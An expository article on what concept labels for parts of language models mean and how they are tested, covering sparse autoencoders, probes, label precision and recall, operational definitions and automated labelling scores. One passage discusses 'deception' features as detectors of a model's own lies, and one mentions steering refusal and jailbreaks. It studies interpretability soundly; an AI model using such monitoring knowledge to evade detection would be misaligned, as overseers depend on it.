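# Operational Definitions for Concept Labels in AI Interpretability

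## What it means to label part of a model with a concept

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A component is any part of the model that researchers can label, and its activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. People can't understand these numbers directly, so researchers describe them in words. For example, they might say that one unit responds to years, another responds to colour words, and a group of units works out which of two numbers is larger. A concept label is a word or phrase of this kind. Millions of these labels now exist, most of them written by language models, and some researchers hope to use them to monitor and correct AI systems. A label's usefulness depends on what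 it implies about the model and what evidence would show it to be false.

One such label, "references to coffee", belongs to component 30028 in layer 29 of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran the model on a short text about coffee shops and coffins, and the component's activation rose above zero on both. They then gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral that ended in "lowered the", and the model continued with "coffin". When they strongly reduced the component's activation and repeated the prompt, the model continued with "casket".

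The text still described a burial but no longer contained a word beginning with "coff". A reader would expect both results from a label such as "words beginning with coff", but neither from "references to coffee". A better description was possible, since one of the machine-written labels for the same model, for a component in layer 1, reads "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

Steering means raising or lowering a component's activation while the model runs. A coefficient sets the strength and sign of the change. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and the funeral example used −20. The comparison uses only one continuation for each setting, so a single swap of synonyms could be luck. The firing on "coffin" is firmer evidence, and a component in layer 18 shows the same pattern. Its label is about Morocco, but it also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and when Ronge and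 colleagues raised its activation, the model continued the prompt "My day starts" with a paragraph about mornings.

### Neurons, directions, features, probes and circuits

The smallest component that researchers label is the neuron, a single unit that produces one number for each token. Early work looked for neurons that each stood for one thing, but many neurons do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects behaviour tied to both. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. This is still a hypothesis, and the survey cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

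If concepts share neurons, each concept may correspond to a particular mixture of them. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A mixture is a direction φ in that space, and the strength of the concept in an activation h is the projection φᵀh, which is the sum of each number in h times the matching number in φ. A single neuron is the special case in which φ has only one nonzero entry. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

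A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding such directions without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. It is a small second network, and researchers train it to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In its standard form it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

z = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = D z + b

L = average over many tokens of ( ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

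Here h is the model's activation at one token, a list of d numbers. The encoder multiplies it by W, a matrix with m rows and d columns, and adds c, a list of m offsets. The function ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The result is z, a list of m numbers, most of which are zero if training has gone well. The decoder multiplies z by D, a matrix with d rows and m columns, and adds b, a list of d offsets, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. The loss L has two parts. The first, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second contains ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in z, and the positive number λ sets how heavily training penalises this sum.

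Each column of D, called a feature, is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of z is how active that direction is. D has more columns than the activation vector has entries. In the SAEs for Llama 3.1, m is eight times d, giving 32,768 features per layer and more than a million over the model's 32 layers. Designers usually hold the columns of D to length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D to match, without making z any sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

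L contains no term for coffee or any other concept. Training rewards a close reconstruction from few items. The labels are added afterwards, typically by a language model that is given texts on which a feature fires and writes a phrase to cover them. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct closely from few items even when its labels are wrong.

With a probe, the researcher instead chooses the concept first, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart using the model's activations. A linear classifier learns a list of weights w and an offset, and computes w·h plus the offset, so a linear probe also picks out a direction. Anyone can check the probe's label against the examples, but the probe may still succeed on them for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues mention that a probe for parts of speech can exploit differences in word frequency between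 them.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform one function. Researchers represent it as a graph whose nodes are neurons, features or larger blocks of the model and whose edges show where information flows. In one much-studied example, two attention heads (parts that carry information from one token to another) work together to pick up a pattern in the prompt. A circuit's label describes what the circuit does, not just what it responds to. Researchers commonly judge the label by whether the circuit alone can recover the model's performance on prompts that require that function.

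### Four claims behind one label

A feature labeled "sentiment" may predict sentiment, it may work well for steering sentiment, or the model's own decision about sentiment may depend on it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that one word can cover several claims, each with its own test. For labels in general, it helps to distinguish four claims.

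The weakest claim is that the component responds to the concept, for example by activating on glowing reviews but not on shopping lists. Researchers can test this with texts alone, as long as some of the texts should not activate the component.

Another claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. This can be true even if no single neuron or feature tracks sentiment, because a probe can combine information spread across a whole layer. High probe accuracy on new examples supports the claim, but it does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Low accuracy is only weak evidence against the claim, because a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

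The claim that the model uses the component is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a toy case, based on a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit acts on two numbers at once. The first tracks the input but has no effect downstream, and the second could affect the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries the signal from the first to the second and changes the answer, while the number that normally determines the answer stays the same. The edit therefore causes the new answer without locating the route by which the unedited model reaches its own. An intervention can also make a component that the model does use look unnecessary, because another route produces the same result.

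Finally, a reader may take the label to mean that the model itself does the thing named, or is in the state named. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", which fires on words such as "grief" and "sorrow". With the feature turned up, the model continued a sentence that began with summer by writing the complaints of a parent who dislikes the beach. Without steering, it wrote about happy family outings. This is fair evidence that the feature responds to sad language and can produce it, but no evidence that the model regrets anything. Nobody would make this mistake with a label such as "coffee", but it is easy to make with "deception", because that word would suit both a feature that fires on stories about liars and one that fires when the model's own answer is a lie. Evidence that the model itself does what the label names, or is in that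 state, has to come from the model's behaviour and not just from the texts it processes.

Published definitions tend to combine some of these claims. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean any geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to," the presence or expression of a concept, so the term covers more than an SAE's dictionary items. Ronge and colleagues use a similar two-part definition from Freiesleben. A part of the model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role of the concept in the model's prediction. Both definitions require more evidence than automated labelling provides, because the labelling procedure uses activations and doesn't test their effect on output.

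The feature from layer 29 is active when the word "coffee" appears, so it meets the first condition of the two-part definition as worded, even though it is also active at other times. The word "predictive" rules out such features to some extent, but the definition doesn't specify how predictive a feature must be.

### Measuring how well a label fits

To put numbers on the fit, one can treat a label as a prediction of when the component will fire, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, do. The prediction can fail in two ways. A text may fit the label and leave the component silent, or the component may fire on a text that does not fit. Each kind of error has its own score:

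label precision = (texts that fit the label and make the component fire) ÷ (all texts that fit the label)

label recall = (texts that fit the label and make the component fire) ÷ (all texts that make the component fire)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example that uses pictures instead of texts. Two of the six pictures show dogs, and the others show a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on both dog pictures and the cat picture. Four candidate labels score as follows.

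| Label | Pictures that fit | Pictures that make it fire | Both | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |

A label that is too narrow lowers recall but not precision, and a label that is too broad does the reverse. Only "pet" has perfect precision and recall. The same calculation works for a direction, a probe or an SAE feature, because it requires only a number for each input and a rule for what counts as firing.

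Readers who know precision and recall from medical tests or spam filters may find the terms confusing here, because they are swapped. A test or filter predicts whether the concept is present, whereas here the label predicts whether the component fires. If someone uses the component as a detector, label precision becomes its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and label recall becomes the share of its detections that are correct. As a cat detector, the neuron in the table has a sensitivity of 100%, because it fires on the only cat, but only one in three of its detections is correct. It also fires on two of the five pictures without a cat, a false-positive rate of 40%.

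The share of correct alarms depends on how common the concept is. If the same neuron is tested on 10 cats and 990 dogs, its sensitivity as a cat detector is still 100%, but only 1% of its alarms are correct. The coffee label's scores also depend on the mix of texts. Each mention of a coffin lowers its label recall without changing its label precision, so its label recall would be high on café reviews and low on an undertakers' trade journal. A label's score therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts were used to calculate it.

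Ronge and colleagues also found a more extreme case. A feature in layer 15 has a label about climate change and its impacts, but it fires on 96.67% of all tokens. If 1% of tokens came from passages on that subject, only about 1% of the feature's firings could fit the label, even if it fired on every one of those tokens.

### The rest of the coffee study

Ronge and colleagues had set out to replicate *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which used SAEs to extract features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model's internals, so they worked with Llama 3.1 and public SAEs. Their dictionaries were also far smaller than the largest in the original work, which had about 34 million features. A larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into finer ones, so it might have separated coffee from coffins.

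Much of the original work held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily over four sets of sentences that ranged from physics and irrigation, through cafés and hot drinks, to cappuccino. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas without steering and about coffee with a steering coefficient of 2. At −2, it left coffee out of a sentence about Swedish breakfasts where coffee clearly belonged. Features for regret, conditional phrases such as "would have", and lists also behaved much as their labels suggested.

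Other labels did not match how their features behaved. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fired on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but just as readily on the exposure of a photograph. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote that a photographer can adjust the "way a picture looks" instead of the "exposure". Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the label is wrong or the feature combines several concepts. They also found three features in different layers with the identical label "references to coffee", including the one from the funeral example. These features fired on different inputs, and steering them had different effects.

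These findings come from selected examples. Ronge and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or even properly representative, so their study gives no estimate of how many of the million or so labels are wrong. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find, which is a reasonable warning. For someone deciding whether to trust a particular label, the more useful result is that the wording did not indicate which labels were reliable. For example, "references to coffee" sounds no less reliable than "mentions of coffee and related terms".

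The effect of steering depended on the layer and on the strength, which is set by a coefficient. It worked best in the middle layers, but tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to change little in late ones. A feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature about the effects of coffee on health produced the answer coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 the model's first answer was a cup of hot tea, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. A researcher who tested the tennis feature only at 1, or the health feature only at 6, would have had some reason to reject a label that another coefficient supports. A steering result is therefore evidence for or against a label only when considered with its layer and coefficient, and it is stronger evidence if the researcher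 chose both before looking at the output.

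## What an operational definition is and what it can settle

An operational definition states the procedure and threshold people will use to judge a claim true or false. For example, a researcher who names the layer and the coefficient before steering a feature has written part of one. Physicists and psychologists have long disagreed about how much such a definition can do, and their disagreement bears on what researchers should require of a concept label.

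### Bridgman's street car

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman reached nearly 100 times the pressure anyone had produced before. Existing gauges failed at such pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his philosophy partly to this problem and partly to the shock of Einstein's special relativity.

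Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that any concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. One measures a house by laying a measuring rod along it repeatedly and counting. One can measure a moving street car the same way after climbing aboard with the rod, if the car is slow enough to board. Much faster objects need another procedure, and Bridgman held that another procedure strictly means another concept, which should have its own name. In practice he let scientists keep one name if the procedures agreed wherever both could be used. He thought this discipline would have prepared physicists for Einstein, because they would have noticed that "simultaneous" had no settled meaning for distant events until someone said how to check it.

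Most philosophers came to reject the doctrine. Carl Hempel objected that every new way of measuring length or temperature would create a new concept, while science aims at a simple and unified account. The same would happen to labels. "Sentiment" as read by a probe, "sentiment" as changed by steering and "sentiment" as tested on a different set of reviews would be three concepts, and studies that measured sentiment in different ways could never contradict each other.

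Donald Gillies also pointed out that if a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, the procedure cannot be wrong. Under this strict operationalism, if "coffee" meant only whatever makes the coffee feature from layer 29 fire, its firing on "coffin" would not be a mistake, and we couldn't use it to show that the label was bad.

Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his remark about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite him for a weaker principle, that every conclusion about a model's mechanisms depends on how researchers measured them. For instance, when researchers copy activations from one run into another, the result can vary with how they altered the input and how they scored the output. On this view, the procedure is part of the evidence, so readers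 need to know it, but it is not the meaning of the concept.

### Construct validity: a concept tied to many tests

Psychologists took up operationalism more eagerly than anyone else. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since an animal's last feeding, which he could control. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. But two rats that ate at noon may need different amounts of food by evening if one has spent the afternoon running. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will not accept hours without food as its equivalent, because that measure ignores the energy the animal has used.

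They called such an attribute a construct, something psychologists postulate in people and expect test results to reflect. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the construct when no single criterion is good enough to settle the question. In their main example, scores on an imaginary test X have a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no linear relation.) The scores can be used to predict sweating without interpretation, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires it. X might instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting.

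Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. Test X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with an anxiety state score highest on average among four groups, and those diagnosed with psychopathic personality score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results defines anxiety, but together they support the interpretation that X measures it, provided that the theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that appeared and does not predict the ones that failed to appear.

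Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. Their view gives researchers more freedom than Bridgman's, but with limits. Some of the laws must involve observable things, the steps of inference must be public, and researchers cannot keep an interpretation whose predictions repeatedly fail.

The network can also correct the criterion it started from. People first identified heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury column as a measure because it roughly agreed with touch. But observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt, melting points varied little on the thermometer, and a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. People now trust the thermometer over touch when the two conflict. Human judgments of text, the usual criterion for a label, could in principle be overruled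 in the same way, but a feature that doesn't match those judgments would first have to show comparable advantages.

### Discriminant validity: a test that agrees with too much

Agreement between tests of the same concept can mislead on its own, because those tests may also agree with tests of other concepts. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring the same concept agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure responds to its own concept and not to others that tend to occur with it.

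Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike had studied in 1936 alongside a test of general mental alertness. They compared three parts of the social test (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) with three parts of the alertness test (learning ability, comprehension and vocabulary). If social intelligence is a separate ability, the social parts should agree more closely with one another than with the alertness parts.

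The social parts correlated less strongly with one another (.30, .23 and .31, an average of .28) than with the alertness parts they were not paired with (an average of .33). Sense-of-humour scores correlated more strongly with vocabulary (.40) than with memory for faces (.30). All the correlations were positive, so someone looking only at the social test might have taken them as support for it.

Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score mixes the trait with the method. In an older study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because a good general impression raised both. A similar problem can affect a label when all the test texts come from one source. If a single language model wrote every example of "sadness", the feature may be responding to that model's style of writing about sadness.

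### McDermott's warning about names

The psychologists had test scores to argue about, but in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of AI researchers who had little more than a name. A programmer would call a main loop "UNDERSTAND", and readers, and above all the programmer, would believe that the program understood something. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. His advice, which *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes, was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay from Read the Sequences that takes up the warning, gives another of his examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves only a link between a word and a serial number.

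Each SAE feature has a layer and a number, which already serve as a name like G0034, so McDermott's test is easy to apply. Applying it to the label "references to coffee" means deleting that phrase and listing what anyone has observed about feature 30028 in layer 29. The programmers McDermott criticized named routines after what they hoped the routines would do. A feature's label, however, has some evidence behind it, because a person or model chose it after looking at texts on which the feature fires, but the label can still cover far more than those texts.

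### Fixing the evidence without exhausting the concept

An operational definition can be exhaustive or working. An *exhaustive* definition gives the concept's whole meaning, so that hunger is nothing more than hours without food. A *working* definition fixes only what will count as evidence in a particular study. For example, a study might count rats as hungry after 22 hours without food, even if hunger involves more than that. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks psychologists who offered operational definitions were mostly giving working ones, "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts".

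Researchers need only a working definition to meet the demand that a label come with a stated test. Hempel's objection is then much weaker, because two teams can use different tests for sentiment and still be investigating the same thing. Gillies's objection is also much weaker, because critics can argue that a working definition is a bad one.

A working definition can settle whether a component passed the test that its author stated, but not whether the test captures the concept. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Writing down both meanings will stop each psychologist from treating the other's result as support for a claim the other never tested, but it will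 not decide who uses the word properly.

It must also be possible for the label to fail the test. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features against 27 criteria, objects that it is circular to test a "deception" label by whether the feature fires on deceptive text, because the label came from the feature's firings. The objection holds for the texts that produced the label. The label can fail on new texts chosen without looking at the feature, although success would still leave other explanations open.

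### Two readings of "deception feature"

A realist takes "deception feature" to mean the part of the model that carries its concept of deception, or the state the model is in when it deceives. An instrumentalist takes the phrase to mean only that a direction in activation space predicts deceptive text well and can be used to steer the model towards or away from it.

Denny Borsboom's strictly realist account of validity in psychology requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds this hard to defend for language models. He finds it unclear what having an ability such as reasoning would add to behaving as if one had it, and interpretability has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge.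 He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, which does not require deciding whether the attribute exists. His subject is benchmark scores, and the problem changes somewhat for features, because a direction in activation space certainly exists and the doubt is about whether "deception" correctly describes what it does.

Some interpretability researchers are committed to realism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as valid only if it refers to real entities within the model, traces a causal chain step by step and yields testable predictions. To meet this standard, a feature must fire on the right texts, and the model must also use the information the feature carries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) lists such use among Harding's criteria for representation.

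Another of her criteria is that misrepresentation be possible. *Use and usability* (2026) shows why correlation cannot supply it. A person wearing prism glasses reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the correlation gives no basis for calling the state mistaken. The coffee feature raises the same difficulty. When it fires on "coffin", either the model has mistaken a coffin for something to do with coffee or the label is wrong, and activations alone cannot decide between them. (*Representation in large language models* itself drops this criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves.)

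Deception also requires intention on the standard philosophical view, and it is controversial whether language models have intentions, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They also discuss the view that a model's internal state can be more or less belief-like, depending on how well it meets several requirements. A realist about deception could likewise treat deception as a matter of degree.

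The instrumental reading avoids these questions. A detector that catches most lies with few false alarms is useful even if nobody knows what the direction represents. However, its test results apply only to the conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

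For safety, the realist and instrumentalist readings differ mainly in whether they give us reason to expect a detector to work on new kinds of deception. We have that reason if the model relies on the detector's direction whenever it deceives, but not if the direction was merely correlated with the deceptive texts in one dataset. A test on stated inputs is useful under both readings. An instrumentalist takes the claim to mean only that the direction passes the test, while a realist treats passing as evidence for a further claim, such as that the model relies on the direction when it deceives.

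### A specification in seven parts

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the hypotheses that their evidence cannot tell apart. Researchers can apply the same idea to a single label by filling in seven entries. The table shows these entries for an imaginary feature labelled "days of the week".

| Part | What it fixes | Entry for "days of the week" |
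|---|---|---|
| Component | Where to look | One numbered feature of a named SAE, at layer 12 of a named model |
| Concept | What the label includes and leaves out | The English words "Monday" to "Sunday" used for days; no abbreviations, no people called Friday |
| Population of inputs | Where the claim should hold | English news articles that played no part in writing the label |
| Criterion | What decides whether the concept is present | A word list, plus a reader who removes names of people |
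| Threshold | What counts as firing | Activation above a tenth of the feature's highest value on a separate set of articles |
| Tolerated error | How many mistakes the claim survives | Label precision of at least 95% and label recall of at least 90% |
| Rival explanations | What else could produce the result | Month names; other words ending in "day"; other capitalised words after "on". The feature must fire on under 5% of each |

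Suppose the articles contain a million words, of which 5,000 are names of days. The feature fires on 4,800 of these and on 400 other words. Its label precision is 4,800 ÷ 5,000, or 96%, and its label recall is 4,800 ÷ 5,200, or about 92%, so it meets both limits. Its false-positive rate is only 0.04%. But suppose 300 of the 400 other words are words such as "birthday" and "holiday", and the articles contain only 500 such words. The feature then fires on 60% of them, and the label fails. The overall scores are still good because these words are rare in the news. "Words ending in day" would be the obvious next label to test, on fresh articles.

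These entries cover the claim that the feature responds to days of the week. If the label is supposed to mean that the model uses the feature, the criterion has to include an intervention, such as removing the feature and checking whether the model can still complete "The day after Monday is".

The same form is harder to fill in for a feature labelled "aggressiveness". The component is just as easy to name, but writing the concept entry means choosing one of the two psychologists' meanings, or including both and risking testing a mixture. The population matters more, because "attack" and "crush" are ordinary words in football reports. The threshold also matters more, because aggressiveness comes in degrees and being Monday does not.

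The criterion is the hardest entry, because no word list is adequate and human raters will differ. If two raters agree on only 80 of 100 texts, a feature can match only one of them on each of the other 20, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 90%. Requiring 95% agreement with both would reject every possible feature. The raters are also not clearly right when a feature disagrees with them. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" serve as the criterion for a drawing test. Asked why he rated an easy-going patient as rigid, he mentions that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, but the drawing test might be as good a sign of rigidity as that.

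The list of rival concepts has no end either. Anger, swearing, criticism, commands and sarcasm all tend to accompany aggression, and excluding five of them does not rule out a sixth. A researcher can narrow the label to something like "threats of violence", on which raters will probably agree more often. Or they can keep the broad label and give it several partial criteria, as Cronbach and Meehl did for anxiety. Applying several criteria is easier with models than with people. Freiesleben notes that psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, whereas running one more test on the same language model takes little effort.

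## How labels are written and scored

A researcher can fill in those seven entries for one feature but not for a million. Most labels therefore come from automated interpretability, in which one language model writes a label for each component and another model, or another copy of the same one, scores it. Researchers use the scores to decide which labels to trust and to compare SAEs. A score of 0.9 can mean different things depending on the question the scoring model was asked and the texts it was given.

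### OpenAI's method for neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and record how strongly the neuron activates at each token.
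2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts with the strongest activations, and ask for a short label.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4 the label and some evaluation texts without their activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The result is the simulation score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

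simulation score = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

Here a is the real activation at one token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Each sum runs over all tokens in all the evaluation texts. A perfect match scores 1. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a prediction of 3, 0, 6 scores the same as one of 1, 0, 2.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test. They could run GPT-2 with the predicted activations in place of the neuron's real ones and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

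ablation score = 1 − (shift caused by the predicted activations) ÷ (shift caused by the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means that the predictions can replace the neuron without changing the output, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. This score took a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. The low scores were partly due to the neurons being hard to label. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 for neurons, but it rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easier to label. The search optimised the score itself, so the comparison somewhat overstates the directions' advantage.

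The choice of evaluation texts also affected the scores. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of texts may contain hardly any firings. The researchers therefore mixed top-activating texts with random ones. Chen reanalysed 400 of the neurons with a rule that ignores both the label and the words, predicting 1 for every token in the five top texts and 0 for every other token. The rule scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 was not told which texts were the top ones, so it cannot have used this rule. But the result means that a simulator can get much of the available score by recognising the right kind of text, even if it cannot tell which token makes the neuron fire.

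### Detection and fuzzing

Anthropic's researchers soon applied the same approach to SAE features. There were so many features that compute became a serious problem, since simulation requires a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that needs less compute and is now widely used. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of web text and collected the passages on which each feature fired. To label each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentioned return and reversal.

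Even 10 million tokens were too few for some features. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model, has about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of them never fired and 30% fired at most 200 times.

Paulo and colleagues score a label as a classifier, by how well it separates texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not. Most of their scores use these same two groups of texts, but the scoring model does a different task for each score.

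| Score | What the scoring model gets | What it does | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | Predicts the activation at each token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | The label and a text | Says whether the feature fires anywhere in it | Accuracy |
| Fuzzing | The label and a text with some tokens marked | Says whether the marked tokens fit the label | Accuracy |
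| Surprisal | The text, with and without the label | Assigns the text a probability each time | AUROC of the gain from the label |
| Embedding | The label and the text, separately | Turns each into a list of numbers | AUROC of their similarity |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is guessing. For detection and fuzzing, researchers often use balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes:

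balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

In detection, the positives are texts on which the feature fires and the negatives are texts on which it does not. In fuzzing, the positives are texts with the tokens on which the feature fires marked. Some pipelines make the negatives by marking other tokens in texts on which it fires, and others by marking tokens in texts on which it does not.

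Comparing a label's detection and fuzzing scores can show what the label leaves out. A label that identifies the right token but not the context in which the feature fires on it may score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. With Llama 70B as the scoring model, fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features and detection $588. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the predictions are obtained.

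Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages of text. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). This is some reason to prefer fuzzing, but human ratings, like the automated scores, can be high for a label that is too broad. A person who sees the label "the word stop" beside a text that contains "don't stop" will probably rate it highly, even if the feature doesn't activate on most other uses of "stop".

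Some features score badly because their role is easier to see in the model's output than in its input. One feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no single meaning, or that researchers looked for its meaning in the input instead of the output.

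### The word "stop"

A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is "the word stop", and that 100 texts in a collection of 100,000 contain the word, 10 of them after "don't" or "won't". All 10 texts on which the feature fires fit the label, so its label recall is 100%. But the feature fires on only 10 of the 100 texts that fit the label, so its label precision is 10%.

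A detection test of the label might use 10 activating texts and 10 random texts on which the feature does not fire. Only about one text in 1,000 contains "stop" without the feature firing, so there is about a 99% chance that none of the random texts contains it. In that case, the scoring model accepts all the activating texts and rejects all the random ones, so its balanced accuracy is 100%, the same as with the correct label.

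The outcome depends on both the formula and the texts:

| Test | "the word stop" | "stop after don't or won't" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, random negatives without "stop" | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy, all 100,000 texts | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy, negatives that all contain "stop" | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation, all 100,000 texts | 0.32 | 1 |
| F1, all 100,000 texts | 18% | 100% |

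F1 combines the two kinds of error: 2 × label precision × label recall ÷ (label precision + label recall). It is low whenever precision or recall is low. The mistake barely lowers balanced accuracy, even on the full collection, because the 90 wrong acceptances are a tiny share of the 99,990 texts on which the feature is inactive.

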